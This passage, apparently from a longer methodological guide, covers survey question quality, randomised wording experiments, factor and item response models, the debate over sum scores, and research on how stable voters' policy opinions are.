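F is the attitude, M is the effect of the format, T is the systematic part of the answer and e is random error. With every variable except e standardised to a variance of 1, h² is called the question's reliability and v² its validity, and the format's share of the systematic part is m² = 1 − v². The question's quality is h²v², the share of the variance in answers that comes from the attitude. For the agree–disagree items in the table, the attitude accounts for .48 of the variance and the format for .16, so reliability is .48 + .16 = .64, validity is .48/.64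 = .75 and quality is .48.

"Reliability" here includes the effect of the format, since that effect is systematic. If all of a scale's items share one format, averaging them removes the random error but leaves the attitude and the format effect. Validity in this sense is therefore also the maximum share of the scale's variance that the attitude can account for, which is 83% in the first example.

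Estimating this model in the ordinary way requires three formats, so each person would have to answer every question three times. In 2004, Saris and two other statisticians, Albert Satorra and Germà Coenders, found a way to do it with two answers per person. Everyone answers in one format, then random groups each answer again in one of the others. The European Social Survey, which interviews samples of people across Europe, puts about an hour of other questions between the two answers. Its *Data Quality Assessment* says it used two random groups in its first seven rounds and has used three since the eighth, to improve the estimates.

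Survey questions typically leave much room for improvement. Andrews found that between 50% and 83% of the variance was valid in about two thirds of the measures he examined. Average quality in the European Social Survey has ranged from .25 for the worst questions to .88 for the best, depending on the topic and the answer scale.

A designer who can't run such an experiment can consult the Survey Quality Predictor, a free online system that predicts a question's reliability and validity from its characteristics. Saris and Irmtraud Gallhofer built it on a statistical analysis of earlier experiments. By 2018 it drew on 3,700 estimates from 30 countries, and its predictions explained 65% of the variation in reliability and 84% in validity, according to *Prediction of the quality of survey* (2018), slides from the Swiss social science centre FORS. The slides caution that coders have to judge some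 characteristics subjectively, such as how socially desirable an answer is. Felderer, Repke and colleagues have since updated the algorithm in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (2026).

Because the method works from correlations, it cannot detect a wording that raises everyone's support by the same amount. A question may therefore have excellent predicted quality and still show a majority for the wrong side. Detecting such a shift still requires randomised wordings.

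Some surveys include a randomised experiment for another purpose, such as testing a campaign message by showing it to only half the respondents. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, show how to use such an experiment to check whether items share errors. If the message changes the attitude, it should change the answers to each item in proportion to how strongly the item reflects that attitude, which gives one estimate of this strength. Researchers can get a second estimate from the correlations between items, but only if the items' errors are independent. A difference between the two estimates is a sign that the items share errors.

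Suppose three items reflect an attitude equally strongly, with V(X) = 1, and items 1 and 2 share an error with a variance of 0.2. The campaign moves items 1 and 3 equally, so the ratio of its effects on them is 1. But item 3's covariance with item 2, divided by item 1's covariance with item 2, is 1/1.2 = .83, and the mismatch exposes the shared error. If all three items shared the error, the second ratio would be 1.2/1.2 = 1 and the check would miss it. A battery that uses one format throughout can therefore pass the check despite a shared error, which is another reason to follow Fu and Green's advice to measure an attitude in different ways.

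### Randomising whole scales and whole topics

Saris and colleagues report an experiment that changed the wording of every item in a short battery. In 14 countries, interviewers first asked people directly how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients, treat them as equals and discuss a treatment before deciding on it. Later in the interview, one random group judged statements that doctors "usually" do these things, and another judged statements that they "rarely" do. The table gives the average estimates for the questions about equal treatment and discussing treatment.

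| Version | Reliability | Validity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | .76 and .74 | 1 and 1 | .76 and .74 |
| Agree–disagree, "usually" | .59 and .59 | .68 and .62 | .40 and .37 |
| Agree–disagree, "rarely" | .45 and .46 | .37 and .41 | .18 and .20 |

Changing one adverb halved the quality of the questions. With a validity of about .40, a scale of "rarely" statements would get more of its variance from the format than from people's views of doctors, however long it was. The first question, about keeping the truth from patients, worked badly in every version, with a quality of .21 even when interviewers asked it directly. Saris and colleagues suspect that people don't know what doctors hide from them.

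Some questions are poor because of random error rather than shared error. In a second experiment, on people's jobs, statements with answers from "not at all true" to "very true" had a quality of about .6 across ten countries, against about .8 for direct questions. Validity was close to 1 for both, and the difference came from random error. Asking more questions would have helped here but done little for the "rarely" statements. The ranking was reversed in Belgium, where quality was about .9 for the statements and .5 for the direct questions, so a designer can't assume the usual ranking holds everywhere.

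The doctors experiment shows how a wording affects the shared variance. Saris and colleagues report the quality of each question but not the battery's average score under each wording, so readers cannot tell how far "rarely" and "usually" shifted the answers.

Political scientists face a similar problem when they design experiments. To test whether people follow their party, a researcher might tell respondents where Democrats and Republicans stand on legalising marijuana and see whether their answers change. The result may not hold for another issue, such as importing medicines. Clifford and Rainey, in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, call the chosen issue the experiment's topic and describe how to analyse experiments that use many topics. The researcher draws a random sample of topics, runs the experiment on each, and fits a model that estimates the average effect and how much it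 varies across topics.

An application to party positions drew 48 policies from an archive of opinion polls. The effect varied across policies with a standard deviation of about 0.18, on an answer scale where individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.87. This variation matters a great deal to someone who tests only one policy. With 1,000 respondents, a 95% confidence interval from an experiment on one randomly chosen policy would contain the average effect across policies only 72% of the time. With 3,000 respondents the figure would fall to 51%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around that one policy's effect. Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, recommend 25 to 50 topics and 20% to 50% more respondents.

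The same reasoning applies to wordings. Suppose fair wordings of a question shift its result by amounts with a standard deviation of four points. About 8% of pairs of wordings would then differ by more than ten points, which fits Frankovic's remark that double-digit gaps are the exception. Suppose also that an organisation asks 1,000 respondents one question each, and that about half of them support the policy.

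| Wordings | People per wording | Margin of error, including the choice of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±8.4 points |
| 4 | 250 | ±5.0 points |
| 25 | 40 | ±3.5 points |

For a sample of 1,000 people, pollsters usually publish a margin of error of ±3.1 points, which excludes uncertainty from the choice of wording. Using 25 wordings instead of one removes most of that extra uncertainty without additional interviews.

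Two problems make this calculation hard to apply to a real survey. The party experiment sampled policies, and the researchers counted differently worded questions about the same policy as duplicates, so it does not measure how widely wordings vary. There is also no complete list of fair wordings to sample from. Poll archives come closest, but polling organisations reuse their own questions and copy one another's, so a random sample from an archive would share whatever lean the popular wordings have.

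Neither Saris and colleagues nor Clifford and Rainey tested directly whether a multi-item scale shrinks the gap found in a single-item split-ballot experiment. Such a test would ask two random groups about the same ten policies in different wordings, then compare the gap between their average scores with the gaps on the separate items. If each wording were drawn at random from a pool whose effects had a standard deviation of four points, the typical gap should fall from about 5.7 points on one item to 1.8 on the scale. If one group's items all said "welfare" and the other's all said "assistance to the poor", the scale should show about the same gap as a typical item. These are arithmetic predictions that a survey with room for ten questions could test.

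## Fitting factor and item response models

A simple average gives every item the same weight and treats agreement with a mild statement as equal to agreement with an extreme one. Factor models and item response models instead estimate how strongly each item depends on the attitude and how easy the item is to agree with, then use those estimates to score people. Each wording counts as a separate item with its own estimates, so the models can also separate the effect of a wording from real differences between the people who answered it.

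### The one-factor model

For answers that are numbers, such as a rating from 0 to 10, the model is

w_j = ν_j + λ_j θ + ε_j

Theta (θ) is the respondent's position on the latent variable, written X in the classical model. The loading λ_j is how much the answer to item j rises when θ rises by one unit. The intercept ν_j is the average answer of people at θ = 0, and ε_j is the part of the answer that θ doesn't explain. The classical model is the special case in which every loading is 1 and every item has the same amount of error. A rewording that raises everybody's answer by the same amount changes only ν_j.

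Widaman and Revelle (2023), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, point out that ε_j contains any lasting attitude specific to that item as well as random error.

Since nobody observes θ, a researcher can't measure a loading by plotting answers against it. The correlations between items contain the information instead. If θ is the only thing the items have in common, and every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Suppose items 1 and 2 have a correlation of .42, items 1 and 3 have .35, and items 2 and 3 have .30. Then

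λ_1² = .42 × .35 / .30 = .49

so the first loading is .7. Dividing .42 and .35 by .7 gives .6 and .5 for the other two. The error variances are what remains of each item's variance: .51, .64 and .75.

With three items there are three correlations and three loadings, so the model can nearly always reproduce the data and its fit is uninformative. Ten items have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all 45. It usually does this by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed answers most probable. Any large mismatch that remains is evidence against the model.

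### Yes-or-no answers

A straight line can't describe the chance of answering yes, because it eventually rises above 100%. The usual solution is to apply the factor model to an unobserved tendency to agree, λ_j θ + ε_j, with a total variance of 1. A respondent says yes if this tendency is above a threshold τ_j. If the errors follow a bell curve, it follows that

P(agree) = F(a_j(θ − b_j))

This is the two-parameter item response model. F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at 0. The discrimination, a_j, is how steeply the probability of agreeing rises with θ. The difficulty, b_j, is the threshold expressed as a position on the attitude scale, where a respondent is as likely to agree as not. The two sets of numbers convert directly:

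a_j = λ_j / √(1 − λ_j²) and b_j = τ_j / λ_j

*Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) uses the logistic version, in which F(x) is e^x / (1 + e^x). It has almost the same shape as the bell-curve version if a_j is about 1.7 times larger. Setting every a_j to the same value gives the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty.

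The polling organisation's two wordings drew 56% and 44% support from random halves of a sample of 2,000 people. Suppose that everyone in the sample also answered several other items on the subject, and that their answers give both wordings a loading of 0.7. If θ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then 56% of people have a tendency above −0.15 and 44% have one above +0.15, so these are the two values of τ. On the attitude scale, the thresholds are −0.21 and +0.21, and a is 0.98 for both wordings.

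Someone at θ = 0 has a 58% chance of agreeing with the first wording and a 42% chance of agreeing with the second. At θ = 1 the chances are 88% and 78%, and at θ = 2 both are above 95%. Both halves of the sample have the same distribution of attitudes, so in the model the entire twelve-point gap comes from the difference in thresholds.

If the model had only this one answer from each person, it would give a score of 0.49 to those who agreed with the first wording and 0.63 to those who agreed with the second, because agreeing with a harder statement is stronger evidence of support. Those who rejected the first wording would score −0.63, and those who rejected the second −0.49. The average score would be 0 in both halves, whereas coding yes as 1 and no as 0 would give averages of 0.56 and 0.44.

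Most of the gap comes from people near the middle of the scale. Someone who answers at random usually scores near the middle too, so the fitted thresholds can't show whether the wording swayed people with no opinion or people close to the dividing line.

### How the software estimates the thresholds

The item response model assumes that a person's answers are related only through θ. Among people with the same θ, knowing whether someone agrees with one item does not help predict whether they agree with another. A program can therefore multiply the probabilities of the individual answers at a given θ to get the probability of all of them together.

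1. Replace the bell curve of attitudes with a set of positions, each with its share of the population, and guess starting values of a and b for every item.
2. For each respondent, calculate how probable their answers would be at each position, multiply by the share of people there, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose, as a rough version, that a quarter of people are at −1, half at 0 and a quarter at 1. Agreement with the first wording has probabilities of .22, .58 and .88 at the three positions. A respondent who agreed with it is therefore at −1 with probability 10%, at 0 with 51% and at 1 with 39%.
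3. Add these probabilities up over all respondents, to estimate how many people are at each position and how many of them agreed with each item.
4. For each item, choose the a and b whose curve comes closest to those proportions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new values until they stop changing.

A respondent's score is then the average of the positions, weighted by the final probabilities from step 2. Real programs use many more than three positions.

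Many survey questions have ordered answers, such as five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The graded response model handles these with one threshold for each boundary between neighbouring options:

P(option k or higher) = F(a_j(θ − b_jk))

The probability of choosing exactly option k is the probability of choosing k or higher minus the probability of choosing k + 1 or higher. If a is 1 and the four boundaries are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, someone at θ = 0 chooses the five options with probabilities 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7%.

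The boundaries need not be evenly spaced. An average of answers coded 1 to 5 treats the steps from "neither" to "agree" and from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal, while this model estimates both distances. The model can also show that a rewording moved only one boundary, for example by making people reluctant to choose the strongest option.

### The zero of the scale is a convention

Add any constant c to every person's position and to every threshold. The prediction for any person and item depends on

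a_j((θ + c) − (b_j + c)) = a_j(θ − b_j)

The constant cancels, so every predicted answer stays the same. If c is 1 in the running example, the average person moves to 1 and the thresholds to 0.79 and 1.21, and the model still predicts 56% and 44%. No amount of data can show which version is right. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying every θ and b by 2 and halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged.

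Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit for the latent variable. Widaman and Revelle use the most common choice, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fu and Green instead set the loading of one item to 1, so that the latent variable has that item's units, such as points on a rating scale. They object to standardising because it makes the unit depend on the sample. Even if a campaign had the same effect in two large studies, the standardised estimates would differ if one study measured its outcomes with more error.

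Under the usual convention, a score of 0 means that someone is average for the sample, not that they are neutral. If 80% of people in one country support a policy and 20% do in another, fitting the model separately in each country gives the average person a score of 0 in both. Scores alone therefore don't show what a majority wants. To find that out, a researcher has to compare the scores with the threshold of a particular question, and the two wordings in the example have thresholds on opposite sides of the average person.

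### Linking different wordings

The gap could be attributed to the wordings only because the sample was split at random, which justified giving both halves the same mean in the model. If the organisation had used the first wording in one year and the second five years later, a fall from 56% to 44% could have come from the harder wording, a change in public opinion or both.

Items that appear in identical wording in both surveys can separate the two. Suppose that support is 56% with the first wording and 55% with the second, five years later. Both surveys also include the same three other items. The researcher fits the model to each survey separately, with a mean of 0 each time, and finds these thresholds:

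| Item | First survey | Second survey | Second survey plus 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common item 1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Common item 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Common item 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First wording | −0.21 | not asked | not asked |
| Second wording | not asked | −0.19 | 0.21 |

All three common items became 0.4 easier to agree with relative to the average person, which suggests that the average person moved 0.4 towards support. Adding 0.4 to every position and threshold from the second survey puts both surveys on one scale. On that scale, the second wording is harder to agree with than the first, which hid the rise in public support. If loadings and the spread of attitudes didn't change, the old wording would have shown 67% support in the second survey.

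This assumes that the common items kept their meaning. If two of them had shifted by 0.4 and the third by −0.1, the researcher would suspect the third and could drop it. But if all three had acquired the same new connotation, the result would look exactly like a change of opinion, because a shift that affects every item equally is the constant c again, which the researcher can't detect from the data.

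### Scoring groups instead of people

Old opinion polls often asked each person only one or two questions on a subject, too few to score individuals usefully. In *Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model* (2015), the political scientists Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw instead estimated the average position of groups, such as people of the same race living in the same state. They used this method to estimate how liberal each American state's public was on policy in every year from 1972 to 2012.

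The item response model needs only a small change. If attitudes in a group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of the group that agrees with item j is

F(a_j(μ − b_j) / √(1 + a_j²σ²))

where F is the bell-curve version. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and the first wording's values, this is F(0.21/1.4) = F(0.15), which is 56%.

The formula connects a group's position directly to a marginal, so one answer per person is enough as long as the items overlap between polls. Caughey and Warshaw's model also draws on similar groups and neighbouring years to improve the estimates for small groups. This approach relies on the strong assumption that a question's threshold means the same thing in every state.

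### Items that work differently in different groups

An item functions differently in two groups if people with the same attitude have different chances of agreeing depending on their group. The "freedom to speak" wording is a likely case, since Silber and colleagues found that its effect varied between countries. A model that gave each wording a single threshold for all countries would attribute some of that variation to differences in attitude.

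To test for this, a researcher fits the model twice. The first version gives each item the same loading and threshold in every group. The second lets one item's values differ between groups and holds the others equal, which keeps the groups on the same scale. If the second version fits much better, the researcher can keep the item but give it separate values in each group. The test needs some items that work the same way in every group, for the same reason that linking two surveys does.

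Few researchers run such tests. McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, cites a review of 918 scales that psychologists had used to compare groups or points in time. Only 4% of the scales came with any such test.

### How many dimensions

One latent variable may not be enough for differently worded items. In 1984, for example, Smith's "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" items related so differently to people's views of their own taxes that they probably measure partly different attitudes.

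Researchers usually fit models with one, two or more latent variables, or factors, and compare them. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, compared one-factor and two-factor models of 301 pupils' results on six measures of cognitive ability. The RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, is 0 for a perfect model, and researchers often accept values up to .06. The one-factor model had an RMSEA of .20. The model with separate factors for verbal skill and speed had an RMSEA of .05, although it required estimating only one more number, the correlation between the two factors.

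Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability statistic, was .72 when McNeish and Wolf treated all six measures as one scale. Many researchers would have accepted that value and not noticed that the scale mixed two abilities.

The example is less of a discovery than it appears because, as Widaman and Revelle (2024) object in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, the six "items" were whole tests that the original researchers had designed in 1939 to measure two separate abilities. They also criticise McNeish and Wolf for losing information by rounding the results to whole numbers. The model comparison still gave the right answer, but survey researchers rarely know that answer in advance.

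Factors can also come from the questionnaire itself. For example, the error that negatively worded statements share may appear as a second factor. Researchers should therefore check whether the items on each factor share a subject or only a format. Adding factors always improves the fit to the data at hand, so a better test is whether the larger model also predicts the answers of people left out of the fitting.

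### Simple averages against model scores

In practice, simple averages and model scores usually agree closely. Ansolabehere and colleagues scored their issue scales both ways, and the two scores correlated at .97 or above. The three items with loadings of .7, .6 and .5 illustrate why. The best weight for each item is proportional to its loading λ_j divided by its error variance, so the first item gets about twice the weight of the third. The weighted score has a correlation of .81 with the attitude, and the simple average has a correlation of .79, so unequal weights improve the score very little. The two scores correlate with each other at about .98.

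McNeish and Wolf argue that researchers use simple sums too casually. Adding up answers ranks people the same way as a factor model in which every item has the same loading and the same error variance, so they think researchers should justify a sum as they would any other model. They also object to the habit of validating a questionnaire with a model that has unequal loadings, then scoring it with a plain sum.

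McNeish and Wolf's most striking example is two pupils who both totalled 28 on the six measures, the first by doing well on the verbal measures and the second by doing well on the speed measures. The one-factor model had loadings of about .8 for the verbal measures and .2 for the others, so it scored the first pupil well above average (1.43) and the second well below (−0.88). Widaman and Revelle reply that the one-factor model fitted the data badly, which makes both the sum and the model score meaningless. When McNeish and Wolf scored the two abilities separately, sums and model scores correlated at .98 or more. The example therefore supports checking the number of dimensions more than it supports using unequal weights.

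Widaman and Revelle also reject the claim that a sum requires equal loadings. If one factor fits the items, a researcher can calculate the reliability of their sum whatever the loadings are. Sums also make studies easier to compare, because everyone who adds up the same items gets the same scale, whereas estimated weights vary from sample to sample. They accept that model scores may be better for important decisions about individuals, if the weights come from very large samples.

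A stronger defence of the sum comes from item response theory. Sijtsma and colleagues review proofs that cover yes-or-no items with a single latent variable, as long as the chance of agreeing never falls as θ rises. Under these conditions, people with higher sums have a higher θ on average, and a larger share of them are above any given value of θ. The researcher doesn't need to know the exact shape of the curve relating θ to the chance of agreeing with each item. In the Rasch model, the sum contains all the information about θ that the answers provide.

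Sijtsma and colleagues also simulated answers from the two-parameter model and compared sums and model scores with the true positions. The sum was often more accurate, and the model score was never better by much. When the true curves were not the logistic ones the model assumes, the sum was often much more accurate. Errors in the estimated loadings and thresholds make the model score less accurate. The sum avoids this problem because it uses no estimated weights.

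McNeish replies that these conditions are rare. The proofs don't extend to items with more than two ordered options, and one review found that 81% of studies used scales with such items, while 4% used scales with yes-or-no answers. Sijtsma and colleagues had acknowledged this gap, citing simulations in which sums of ordered answers only occasionally misordered people with nearly equal scores. McNeish accepts that the distortion is usually mild but notes that it grows with fewer items and more answer options. He considers it a more serious problem when a scale measures multiple dimensions, because its sum can then rank people incorrectly.

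When everybody answers the same survey items, the evidence favours first fitting a model to check the dimensions and find weak items, then averaging the remaining items. Sijtsma and colleagues limit their argument to this situation. If people answer different wordings, an average counts a yes to an easy wording the same as a yes to a hard one. This adds noise when wordings are randomly assigned, but it would bias comparisons in surveys that gave different wordings to different publics, so those surveys need the model's thresholds.

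### Experiments that change an attitude

A persuasive message and a change of wording can both raise the number of people who agree with an item. The wording change shifts the threshold of that one item, while a message that changes minds shifts responses to every item in proportion to that item's loading.

Fu and Green checked this with an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in which canvassers went door to door to talk with people about immigrants. In the full version, the canvasser and the resident exchanged personal stories without judging each other, and a brief version left out this exchange. In the survey afterwards, five questions about attitudes to undocumented immigrants formed one index, and three questions about immigration policy formed another. The analysis included 1,578 people.

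Fu and Green set the loading of the attitude index to 1 and estimated a loading of 1.55 for the policy index. After adjustment for people's earlier views, the full conversation raised the latent attitude by 0.43 points, with a standard error of 0.10, and the brief one raised it by 0.09, with about the same standard error. The model therefore predicts that the full conversation raised the policy index by 0.43 × 1.55 = 0.67, close to the 0.69 that Fu and Green estimated separately. For the brief conversation, both figures were 0.14. If the visit had only changed how people understood one set of questions, the predictions would probably have been less accurate. Fu and Green also tested whether the indexes worked differently in the three experimental groups, and found a difference that chance alone could plausibly explain (p = .17).

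Their method assumes a straight-line relationship between the latent variable and each measure, and a single yes-or-no item can't satisfy this assumption. In simulations, they added up sets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 such items, and the relationship became straighter with each increase in set size. They expect to need more items if the items share errors from their wording or format.

Using both indexes also reduced the standard error for the full conversation from 0.12, with the attitude index alone, to 0.10. Achieving that reduction with the attitude index alone would have required interviewing nearly 50% more people. Fu and Green compare spending money on more measures with spending it on more respondents. In their example, a researcher with 500 respondents and one measure has another $5,000 to spend on measures at $1,000 each or respondents at $10 each. If the measures have a reliability of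 .75, the best choice is one more measure and 400 more people. If their reliability is only .40, it is two more measures and 300 more people.

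## Testing whether the score reflects opinions people keep

Averaging ten items gives a more reliable measure than asking one, but the improvement does not show whether the noise came from imperfect questions or from people with no fixed opinion. Suppose, as in Converse's "black and white" model, that half of a population holds fixed views on public spending, evenly divided for and against, and that the other half answers every question at random, equally likely to be for or against. If everyone answers one question in two interviews, their answers correlate at .50. With an average of four questions the correlation is .80, and with ten it is .91, because the random answerers' averages cluster near the middle while everyone else's stay at one end or the other. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same figures for a population in which everyone has a fixed attitude and each question has a reliability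 of .50.

The rise in stability from .46 to .77 that Ansolabehere and colleagues found when they combined issue questions therefore fits Converse's account about as well as Achen's. Freeder and colleagues put the problem in an equation:

y = ŷ + u + v + p w

Here y is a person's measured attitude and ŷ is the true one. Measurement error is u, and v is random variation in the considerations that come to mind. The noise in the answers of people who don't know which side of politics a position belongs to is w, and p is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. Averaging shrinks u, v and w alike. Freeder and colleagues quote John Zaller's complaint that correcting for measurement error "simply corrects for all of it, regardless of cause".

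A researcher who could pick out the people who answer as if tossing a coin could confirm that they answer at random, because their averages would have a correlation of 0 between interviews however many questions they answered. But it is difficult to identify these people without using the answers themselves.

### Knowing where the parties stand

Splitting samples by general political knowledge had given mixed results, so Freeder and colleagues tried a narrower kind of knowledge, whether people know which positions belong to the left and which to the right. Some surveys ask respondents to place themselves and the candidates or parties on the same scale. Freeder and colleagues counted people as knowing the positions on an issue if they put the Democratic candidate to the left of the Republican one in both interviews. Someone who guessed, but never put the two candidates at the same point, would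 have a one-half chance of passing in one interview and a one-quarter chance of passing in both.

They used panel surveys with such questions on several issues, from the American National Election Studies, the British Election Studies and a 1976 panel by Thomas Patterson, and ran their own panel in 2015–16. The American panel of 1972–76 had four suitable items, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minority groups. The table shows how stable the four-item scale was in that panel and in a British one from 1992–97, with people grouped by the number of issues on which they placed the candidates or parties correctly.

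| Issues placed correctly | US 1972–76: share of people | Stability | Britain 1992–97: share of people | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | .36 | 10% | .23 |
| 1 | 25% | .55 | 8% | .28 |
| 2 | 13% | .54 | 19% | .52 |
| 3 | 20% | .79 | 22% | .50 |
| 4 | 8% | .88 | 40% | .76 |

The American figure of .88 comes from fewer than 40 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .75 to .95. Even the low end is far above .36, and the pattern recurs in other panels. Across the six panels with four-item scales, average stability was .34 for people who placed the parties correctly on no issue and .82 for those who did so on all four. Across fifths of the 1972–76 sample ranked by general political knowledge, the correlation rose only from .57 to .67, which helps explain why the older test was so inconclusive.

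Longer scales might have shown that the least knowledgeable people also hold stable opinions. Freeder and colleagues tested this with the 25 economic items that Ansolabehere and colleagues had used from the 1992–96 panel. They grouped people by general knowledge because placement questions are too rare to test this with many items. Moving from one item to 25 raised stability from .22 to .52 in the least knowledgeable fifth and from .49 to .86 in the most knowledgeable fifth. If attitudes had not changed and error were the only problem, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict .88 for the bottom group and .96 for the top one. Both groups fell short, the bottom group by much more. Part of the shortfall in each group probably comes from lasting attitudes to single items, which raise the one-item figure used in the prediction.

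Freeder and colleagues counted groups with a correlation of at least .70 as having moderately stable attitudes, and estimated that these groups made up roughly 25% to 50% of the American public, depending on the panel. But among people who knew the positions and disagreed with their own party, answers on most issues swung widely from one interview to the next, with exceptions including abortion, marijuana, women's rights and busing to desegregate schools. Only 70% to 80% of people who know the positions agree with their party on a given issue, so the researchers lowered the estimate to 20% to 40%.

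### What the measurement-error side can answer

One answer is that the correlation depends on how widely a group's attitudes vary as well as on how noisy its answers are. Suppose a four-item average has an error variance of 0.25 in every group and nobody's attitude ever changes. A group whose attitudes have a variance of 2 would have a stability correlation of .89, while a group clustered near the middle, with a variance of 0.15, would have one of .38. Those are almost the figures from 1972–76, although the example assumes no difference in the quality of people's opinions. Freeder and colleagues report that people who know the party positions do hold more extreme views.

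They answered the objection by also measuring how far each person's answers moved between interviews, which doesn't depend on how widely answers vary across the group. The average move on seven-point scales was 0.76 points. Their estimates imply that people who placed the parties correctly on all four issues in both interviews moved about 0.3 points less than people who never placed them correctly. Knowledgeable people with extreme views have less room to move because they can only err towards the middle of the scale, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Less knowledgeable people do seem to answer more erratically.

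Some people may answer erratically because they don't understand the question. Somebody who can't place the candidates on a scale from government health insurance to private insurance may not know what the scale means, and would then mark a random point on it despite having a firm view about doctors' bills. Freeder and colleagues addressed the broader version of this objection by comparing each person's answers across issues. People who knew the candidates' positions on some issues but not others were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew the positions on it. This comparison rules out general carelessness and poor education as explanations, but not trouble understanding a particular question.

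They reply that people who understood the question but disagreed with their party were unstable too. However, error alone would make them look unstable. Suppose that 90% of knowledgeable partisans agree with their party on an issue, nobody ever changes their mind, and every answer has a 13% chance of landing on the wrong side, which is about the error rate needed for 23% of people to switch when they answer a question twice. In the first interview, 20% of these partisans would appear to disagree with their party. More than half of those would actually agree with it, and most of them would give the party's answer at the next interview. Only 45% of the apparent dissenters would dissent again, while 86% of those who appeared to agree would agree again.

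The step from 25–50% to 20–40% therefore looks weak, and the higher range is the safer reading of the evidence. The finding that people without placement knowledge give less stable answers doesn't depend on that step.

Turney, one of the three researchers, later tested a different format for the placement questions in *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (2021). He concluded that the usual American format probably understates what less educated people know, whereas Freeder and colleagues had judged that they were more likely to be overestimating it. He also found that this knowledge has spread a good deal since the 1970s, probably because the parties have moved apart. Whichever view of the format is right, the earlier estimate is probably too low for today's American public, because it draws largely on panels from the 1970s and 1990s.

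### Three periods, and a different way of counting

In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (2015), Freeze and Montgomery reached a much more optimistic conclusion, partly from the same data. They used the American National Election Studies panels of 1972–76 and 1992–96 and a newer panel from 2011–14, each of which asked the same people identical questions in several interviews. Their model is a version of the multitrait-multimethod design in which the issues are the traits. It removes random error and any error that a person's answers share because they come from the same interview.

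The researchers' own summary, *Why we should be more optimistic about the competency of American voters* (2016), gives the average loading of the answers on the underlying issue preferences as .77 in the 1970s, .80 in the 1990s and .90 in the 2010s. Party identification had loadings of .91, .92 and .96 in the same decades. Preferences on abortion in the 1990s and on gay marriage in the 2010s were nearly as steady. People who knew little about politics had only slightly lower loadings, mostly between .70 and .90, and the link between their views on different issues had grown the most over time.

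These loadings can't be compared directly with the correlations in other studies, because the correlation between two answers is the product of their loadings. If answers to the same question in two different years each have a loading of .77, they correlate at about .60. Freeze and Montgomery treat a loading above .6 as a sign of stability, which corresponds to a correlation above .36 between interviews. Freeder and colleagues found a correlation of .36 among the Americans who could place the candidates on none of the issues, and describe correlations of .30 to .40 as weak.

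Once converted, the two sets of results are fairly close. Freeze and Montgomery split their sample by general sophistication, and that split also made little difference in Freeder and colleagues' analysis of the 1972–76 panel. The two teams differ mostly in interpretation. A model that divides answers into a constant preference and a remainder will assign random answers to the remainder, and calling the remainder "error" doesn't show that the questions caused it.

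### How much of an answer stays the same

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates how much of the variation in people's opinions is stable. It uses a survey that David Broockman ran in January 2014 and repeated with some of the same people six weeks later. The survey had 13 policy questions with seven options each. The middle option was always the current policy, and the options on either side of it were the typical positions of the two parties. Having respondents choose among concrete policies should reduce the noise that comes from people using a rating scale in different ways.

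The model describes person i's underlying response to question j in interview t as

Y_ijt = β_j θ_i + η_ij + ε_ijt

Thresholds then turn this number into one of the seven answers, as in the graded response model. θ_i is the person's position on a single left–right dimension, with a variance of 1, and β_j is how strongly answers to the question depend on it. η_ij is the part of the person's view on that question that their other answers don't predict but that stays the same in both interviews. ε_ijt is the part that changes between interviews. Because the three parts are independent, the ideological share of a question's variance is β_j² divided by the total variance, and the other two shares are the variances of η_ij and ε_ijt divided by the same total.

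Averaged over the questions, ideology accounted for 14% of the variance, stable views specific to the question for 42%, and instability for 45%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The ideological share was largest for Medicare, the question-specific share for immigration, and the instability share for unions. Adding a second ideological dimension raised the ideological share to 24% without changing the instability, so it accounted for views that the first model had treated as specific to one question. When Lauderdale and colleagues applied a one-interview version of the model to state legislators who had answered the same questions, ideology accounted for 55% of the variance, compared with 15% for citizens, so legislators evidently could express a consistent outlook through these questions.

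Suppose 14% of the variation in answers comes from a general attitude shared across questions, 42% from stable views on the specific issue, and 44% from instability. The average of ten questions on ten different issues then has a stability of (.14 + .042)/(.14 + .086) = .81, against .56 for one question. The score is steadier because averaging removes nine tenths of the instability, but it also removes nine tenths of the stable issue-specific views, which were three quarters of the lasting opinion in each answer. A researcher who saw only the rise from .56 to .81 could easily take it as proof that the scale had captured what people think about each issue.

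Instability also varied with political knowledge, making up 38% of the variance among people with above-average knowledge and 51% among the rest. Ideology made up 23% and 12%. Stable views on specific policies accounted for the remainder, nearly two fifths in both groups. The less informed half therefore has lasting opinions on individual policies, though a left–right scale describes them poorly. This result is less pessimistic than that of Freeder and colleagues, but the split by knowledge is cruder and the interval was six weeks instead of several years.

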